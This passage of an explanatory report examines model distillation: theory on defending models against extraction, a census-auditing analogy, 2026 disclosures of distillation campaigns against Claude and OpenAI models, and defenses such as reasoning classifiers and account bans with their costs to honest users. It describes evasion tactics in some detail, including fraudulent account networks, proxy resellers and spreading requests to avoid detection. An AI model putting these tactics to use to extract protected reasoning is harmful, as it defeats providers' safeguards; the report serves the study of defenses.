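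The theorem applies only to an attacker who judges candidates by how well they fit the answers and has no other data that might favour one of them. Xian and colleagues present boundary differential privacy as a real example, with results approaching equal scores after 20,000 queries. But its labels near the boundary were right slightly more than half the time, so by their own result on random flips, an attacker who keeps querying should eventually do better. When they searched for the attacker's best queries, nearly all the results favoured the attacker, although they note that the search was designed to favour the attacker.

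Wang, Yang and Ding (2025), in *Model Privacy*, study models that return numbers. They compare defenses that change the answers by the same average squared amount, $U$, and ask how the error in the attacker's copy falls as the number of queries $n$ grows. One of their attackers uses nearest neighbours, a simple method that answers a new question by averaging the stored answers to the most similar questions. For a smooth function of $d$ inputs, and ignoring constant factors, they prove the following:

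| Defense | Squared error of the attacker's copy |
|---|---|
| None | At most $n^{-2/d}$ |
| Independent noise on each answer | $(U/n)^{2/(d+2)}$ |
| The same shift added to every answer | $U$, however large $n$ is |
| Any defense at all | At most $U$ |

With two inputs and independent noise, making 100 times as many queries cuts the squared error to about a tenth. A constant shift is the best defense against this attacker because averaging cannot remove it.

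The last row matters most for a provider because it means that the copy's error can't be much larger than the error customers already accept, whatever the provider does. An attacker can store the answers and respond to each new question with the stored answer to the most similar one, which repeats roughly the mistakes that customers saw. This is close to Xian and colleagues' equal scores, for a different kind of model. The proof assumes that attackers and customers ask similar questions, and an attacker would need to store an enormous number of answers if the model takes many inputs.

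Wang and colleagues also prove that a provider can do much better if it knows the attacker's method. Suppose the attacker fits polynomial curves and uses a standard statistical test to choose how complicated the curve should be. The provider can add a pattern to its answers that makes them look like a more complicated curve, so the attacker fits the wrong one. The copy's error can then exceed the users' error by a factor that grows without limit. But the provider has to see all the queries before it answers any, and an attacker who suspected this defense could switch to nearest neighbours.

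They tested a related idea on a detector of toxic comments. At an assumed one cent per query, an attacker could reach 90% of the detector's performance for about $10, compared with over $1,000 to label the original training data. Shuffling the scores at random hardly slowed the attack. Shifting every score towards the attacker's most common label worked far better, making the copy give nearly every comment the same label. An attacker with a few hundred comments labelled by people would probably notice this and could correct for the shift. The theory allows for an attacker with such extra information, but the experiment didn't test one.

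### A formal claim about language models

These frameworks cover classifiers and numerical functions. *AlignDP* (Gaikwad, 2025) makes a much larger claim, that a form of differential privacy can make language models "un-distillable". The method sorts entries in a log of user data into rare and common ones, withholds details about the rare ones, and adds random noise to the common ones. An aggregator tracks the total privacy budget.

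This protects the log, since each entry is a fact about a user and not something the model can do. Gaikwad tested it in a small simulation with 1,000 users and 20 categories, without a language model or a student model. After 50 queries, the simulated attacker's ranking of the common categories had a correlation of 0.99 with the true one. An attacker who wanted the pattern already had nearly all of it by then, although Gaikwad presents the lack of any further rise as a limit on extraction.

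The guarantee for rare entries is also weak. With the simulation's figures, the formula allows an attacker up to an 89% chance of telling one rare entry from another, so the protection comes mainly from withholding them. Gaikwad acknowledges that the method treats each token separately, although a language model's tokens depend on one another, and that extending it to whole sequences would be difficult. A student model learns from whole sequences, so the method would need that extension before anyone could test whether it prevents distillation.

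## What do limits on access add, and what do they cost users?

A provider can limit who gets its answers, and how many they get, even if it can't make those answers useless for training. Statistical agencies have long similarly restricted access to data they can't safely publish in tables.

### Secure rooms and audited queries

The US Census Bureau keeps its most detailed files in secure research data centers, many of them at universities. To use the files, researchers must propose a project, pass a background check and swear to keep the data confidential for life. They can go to prison for breaking that oath. They work on the Bureau's computers, and staff check the results for disclosure risk before releasing them.

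Limiting access gives some people the full detail without exposing it to everyone. But approval often takes months, so a county planner who needs one figure this week has to use the public table. The checks also depend on the number of projects being small enough for staff to read the results, whereas nobody could read everything a model writes for its customers.

Agencies and database researchers have tried to automate the check with query auditing. The system records a user's questions and refuses a new one if its answer, combined with the earlier answers, would reveal somebody's record. For exact totals, it can treat each answer as an equation and test whether the next one would let the user solve for any person's value. In the fictional block of seven people, an analyst who asks for the total age of the four Black residents gets 194. If the analyst then asks for the total age of the three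 Black females, the system refuses, because subtracting their total, 110, from 194 would give the age of the only Black man.

Two analysts can defeat this by asking one question each. Neither answer reveals anything alone, so the system gives both, and together they reveal that the man is 84. The system could keep one record of questions for all users, but then the first analyst's question would prevent everyone else from asking about the three women.

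Refusals can also reveal information. Suppose an analyst asks for the highest age among the block's three males, gets 84, and then asks for the highest age among two of them. If one of the two is 84, the system can safely answer, since either could be the 84-year-old. If neither is, the answer would reveal that the third man is 84, so the system refuses, but the refusal reveals the same thing. Researchers can fix this by making the system decide whether to refuse without looking at the data. It then has to refuse whenever any possible answer might expose someone, which rules out many harmless questions.

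Auditing would be even harder for a model provider than for an agency, which can at least define when a record becomes solvable. A provider can't identify a single answer at which a student model has learned to program.

### What companies and agencies disclosed in 2026

Model providers face pooled answers on a very large scale. In February Anthropic said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

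The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A cap low enough to slow these campaigns would therefore have hurt many ordinary customers. But usage per account varied. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each must have handled thousands of exchanges.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases involved the company's strongest models, Claude Fable and the Mythos class, and that was a distillation case. Anthropic also accused Zhipu, known abroad as Z.AI, of distilling the cybersecurity skills of leading US models.

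That month, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI (2026) made broader accusations in a joint advisory, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies estimated that these companies had taken billions of tokens across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

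OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, described an operation that began in the first week of July to collect its models' protected reasoning. According to company figures reported in Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), 4,000 users sent 16,000 suspicious prompts on July 24 and 25, an average of four each. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the operation. The campaign showed that attackers can extract reasoning that a provider hides.

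### The answers and the doubts

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American accusations on September 9, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. It argued that they had no basis in fact or law, and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the July activity. Johnson points out that OpenAI offered no technical evidence and declined to share more "for security reasons". The article includes no reply from Moonshot.

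Anthropic has said more about how it identified the companies, citing matching internet addresses, account data that fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and sightings of the same actors by industry partners. That sounds like good evidence, but outsiders can't check it from a description, and Anthropic also uses the campaigns to argue for strict controls on chip exports.

The government's advisory lists twelve models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. The agencies may have gotten some details wrong, and the companies' own evidence doesn't depend on those details, but these problems make it harder to trust the rest of the advisory.

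LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks that distillation as the AI companies describe it is very unlikely to count as theft of trade secrets under current US law. It considers the use of false identities and faked credentials more serious, since these could support a claim under computer fraud law.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, also defines adversarial distillation mainly by unauthorised access and the purpose of building models for a foreign adversary. OpenAI sells tools that let business customers train smaller models on its models' answers. The same questions could therefore come from a paying customer with permission or from a banned competitor, so a provider has to work out who is sending them.

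### Connecting related queries

Providers can rarely tell from a single request whether it is part of an attempt to extract or distill a model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning, which any customer might write. The prompt becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at one narrow skill.

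Providers therefore look for patterns across queries, such as high volume on a few subjects and repetitive wording, and for links between accounts. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, shared payment methods and sent traffic at coordinated times. A provider that finds such links can remove a whole network of accounts at once. The NSA, CISA and FBI also suggest watching for subscriptions with unusually heavy use and for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

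Attackers can weaken each of these signals by spreading their requests across more accounts. An account that sends four prompts shows almost no pattern by itself, so the provider has to connect it to thousands of others to detect anything. Anthropic found that one proxy network, a service that resells access to AI models, ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another replaced it.

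Bought transcripts are a harder problem. A reseller could save every question its real customers ask, along with the answers, and sell the collection to a laboratory. Because nobody wrote the questions to train a model, a detector of suspicious questions would not flag them, though the provider could still act against the reseller for breaking its terms. The data would also be less useful to the laboratory, since it couldn't choose the questions and many would be repetitive or easy.

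The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected attackers receive. Three months earlier, the Commerce Department had banned noise from official statistics, partly because it thought noise undermined trust. The two policies are compatible, since a suspected attacker has a weaker claim to an accurate answer than a citizen reading a census table. But altering answers only for suspects requires identifying them correctly, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay's experiments showed. The agencies report that the Chinese companies run quality checks to detect such countermeasures.

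### How well the new defenses work

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* gave the first results from a large provider. "Early evidence" suggested that new methods had reduced the data distillers harvested by around 90% to 99%. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, 许's article for a Chinese financial news site, describes the measures and the drawbacks that Anthropic acknowledged.

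| Measure | What it does | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on reusing hidden reasoning | Restricts how developers can edit conversations that contain it, and which accounts and models can read it | Some developers have to update their software |
| A two-stage classifier | Blocks requests that look like attempts to extract reasoning | It wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of requests |
| Penalties for repeated attempts | Tightens usage limits and, since September 24, charges for blocked requests if the safeguard's false-positive rate is below 0.1% | Customers can pay for a request that Anthropic blocked by mistake |
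| Account bans | Removed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack starting | Customers banned by mistake lose access to their work |

Anthropic also turned away paying customers, and says it gave up "meaningful revenue" on trillions of tokens. It says the industry's incentives favour doing nothing, because defenses are expensive and distillers pay for what they use.

The 90% to 99% reduction is in the data attackers collected, and it doesn't measure what their student models learned. Reuters quotes Anthropic as saying that "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers" is now 10 to 100 times lower. Attackers can still collect answers and summaries, which that figure doesn't count, and researchers have used these to rebuild much of the useful reasoning.

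In Anthropic's own tests, 许 reports, a student trained on full reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summarised reasoning solved 71.8%. This suggests that withholding all of the raw reasoning from an attacker would lower its student's score on this test by less than nine points, though that is a substantial difference between competing models. It would be useful to know the student's score before either kind of training and after reinforcement learning.

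The outputs attackers can still collect may also be enough to train a student model. According to the industry body Frontier Model Forum's brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a student's ability depends partly on how many outputs the attacker obtains and partly on computing power. A 99% cut to the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would leave about 160,000, slightly more than it attributed to DeepSeek. Zhang and colleagues improved their student models with 10,000 answers, though a laboratory trying to match the best models would presumably need many more.

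A provider can also count only the harvesting it notices, so an attacker who hides better in response to a new defense would disappear from the figures and make the defense look more effective than it was. The 90% to 99% fall therefore probably describes only the attackers Anthropic knows about. Anthropic has a sensible reason to believe the fall is real, since it can see known attackers failing to get what they used to get.

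On November 20, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described a combination of model training, detection and account enforcement. In the company's internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra, its September model, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

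The improvement is very large, but OpenAI chose the attacks. *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report by 新智元, says the company had six AI models take turns trying to extract the reasoning. Human attackers with months to try might find something the models missed. Even at a 0.2% success rate, a million attempts would produce about 2,000 successes, so the defense depends on OpenAI banning accounts before they can make that many attempts. The company reports banning thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others.

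In the same report, OpenAI describes training two copies of one student, one on exact reasoning and the other on summaries and final answers. The copy trained on exact reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests. Like Anthropic's programming result, this supports hiding the exact reasoning, but it provides little evidence about students that are trained further.

### Customers who look like attackers

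A false-positive rate below 0.1% matters little to somebody who asks a few questions a day, but it matters more for software that sends requests automatically. If a programming agent makes 200 requests to finish a task and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of at least one wrongful block is about 18%. Real errors probably cluster, so most customers would never see one, but a teacher who often asks the model to explain its thinking might see many.

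The rate also doesn't measure what share of blocked requests are honest, which depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt and the classifier catches 90% of them. In a million requests, it would block 900 attacks and, at the 0.1% limit, 999 honest requests. More than half of the blocked requests would come from honest users, who would also be charged for them under Anthropic's policy. The actual share could be much higher or lower.

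Mistaken bans do more damage than blocked requests because they can cut people off from old conversations and unfinished projects. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026) reports that complaints about banned OpenAI accounts flooded Chinese social media on November 8. Many of the banned users had resold or shared access, but others were verified students or long-standing subscribers, and some insisted that only they had used their accounts. OpenAI had made no statement, so outsiders did not know whether the bans were related to distillation.

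Such checks seem to affect people with cheap or unusual access the most. Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups because attackers most often used these routes to open fraudulent accounts. Students and small companies have legitimate reasons to use these routes and are the least able to replace them with a corporate contract. Customers in China have no lawful route, since Anthropic doesn't sell Claude there.

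Strong defenses at one company may also just shift distillation to another company's models. The NSA, CISA and FBI found that the Chinese companies automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one, and that they distilled variants of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic makes the same point when it urges other providers to adopt similar measures. For this reason, the agencies want companies to share information about attackers, but if one provider mistook an honest customer for an attacker, sharing would spread that mistake to the others.

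### Withholding a whole domain

A provider can go further and withhold everything its model can do in some field. This is the extreme case of coarsening, because answers lose all their detail on one subject but keep it on others. The main example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable and Mythos greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cybersecurity tasks.

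Answering with a weaker model protects the withheld skill better than anything else a provider can do to its answers. A student can't train on an exploit that the stronger model never wrote, and rewriting, averaging or further queries won't turn the weaker model's answer into the stronger one's. Summaries protect less because they have to keep the key ideas to be useful, and a student can learn from those.

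A skill that the provider withholds can still leak in two ways. The classifier that decides which requests belong to the withheld field will miss some. The field also has no clear boundary, since finding a flaw in one's own program takes much the same skill as finding one in somebody else's, so a student that learns to program from Claude may pick up part of the withheld skill. Hinton and colleagues' small network learned to recognise 3s without seeing any, but it had the large network's full scores to learn from, while a distiller of Claude has only text.

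Withholding one field does not protect the others either. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The skills they list for Moonshot's campaign as a whole include software engineering and mathematics, which customers buy the model for.

Limits on access hurt people who defend computer systems most, since they need to find flaws before attackers do. Anthropic's answer resembles the Census Bureau's research centers. In April it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, to help them secure their software. It later extended the program to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. A volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of free software, or a hospital with one technician, is less likely to be included and may have more flaws to find.

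Security researchers also tend to look like attackers to an automated system. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI banned one for "Cyber Abuse" after they used its tools for reverse engineering, or taking a program apart to work out how it functions. Eleven days later the company apologised and restored the account, adding that it had never prohibited reverse engineering.
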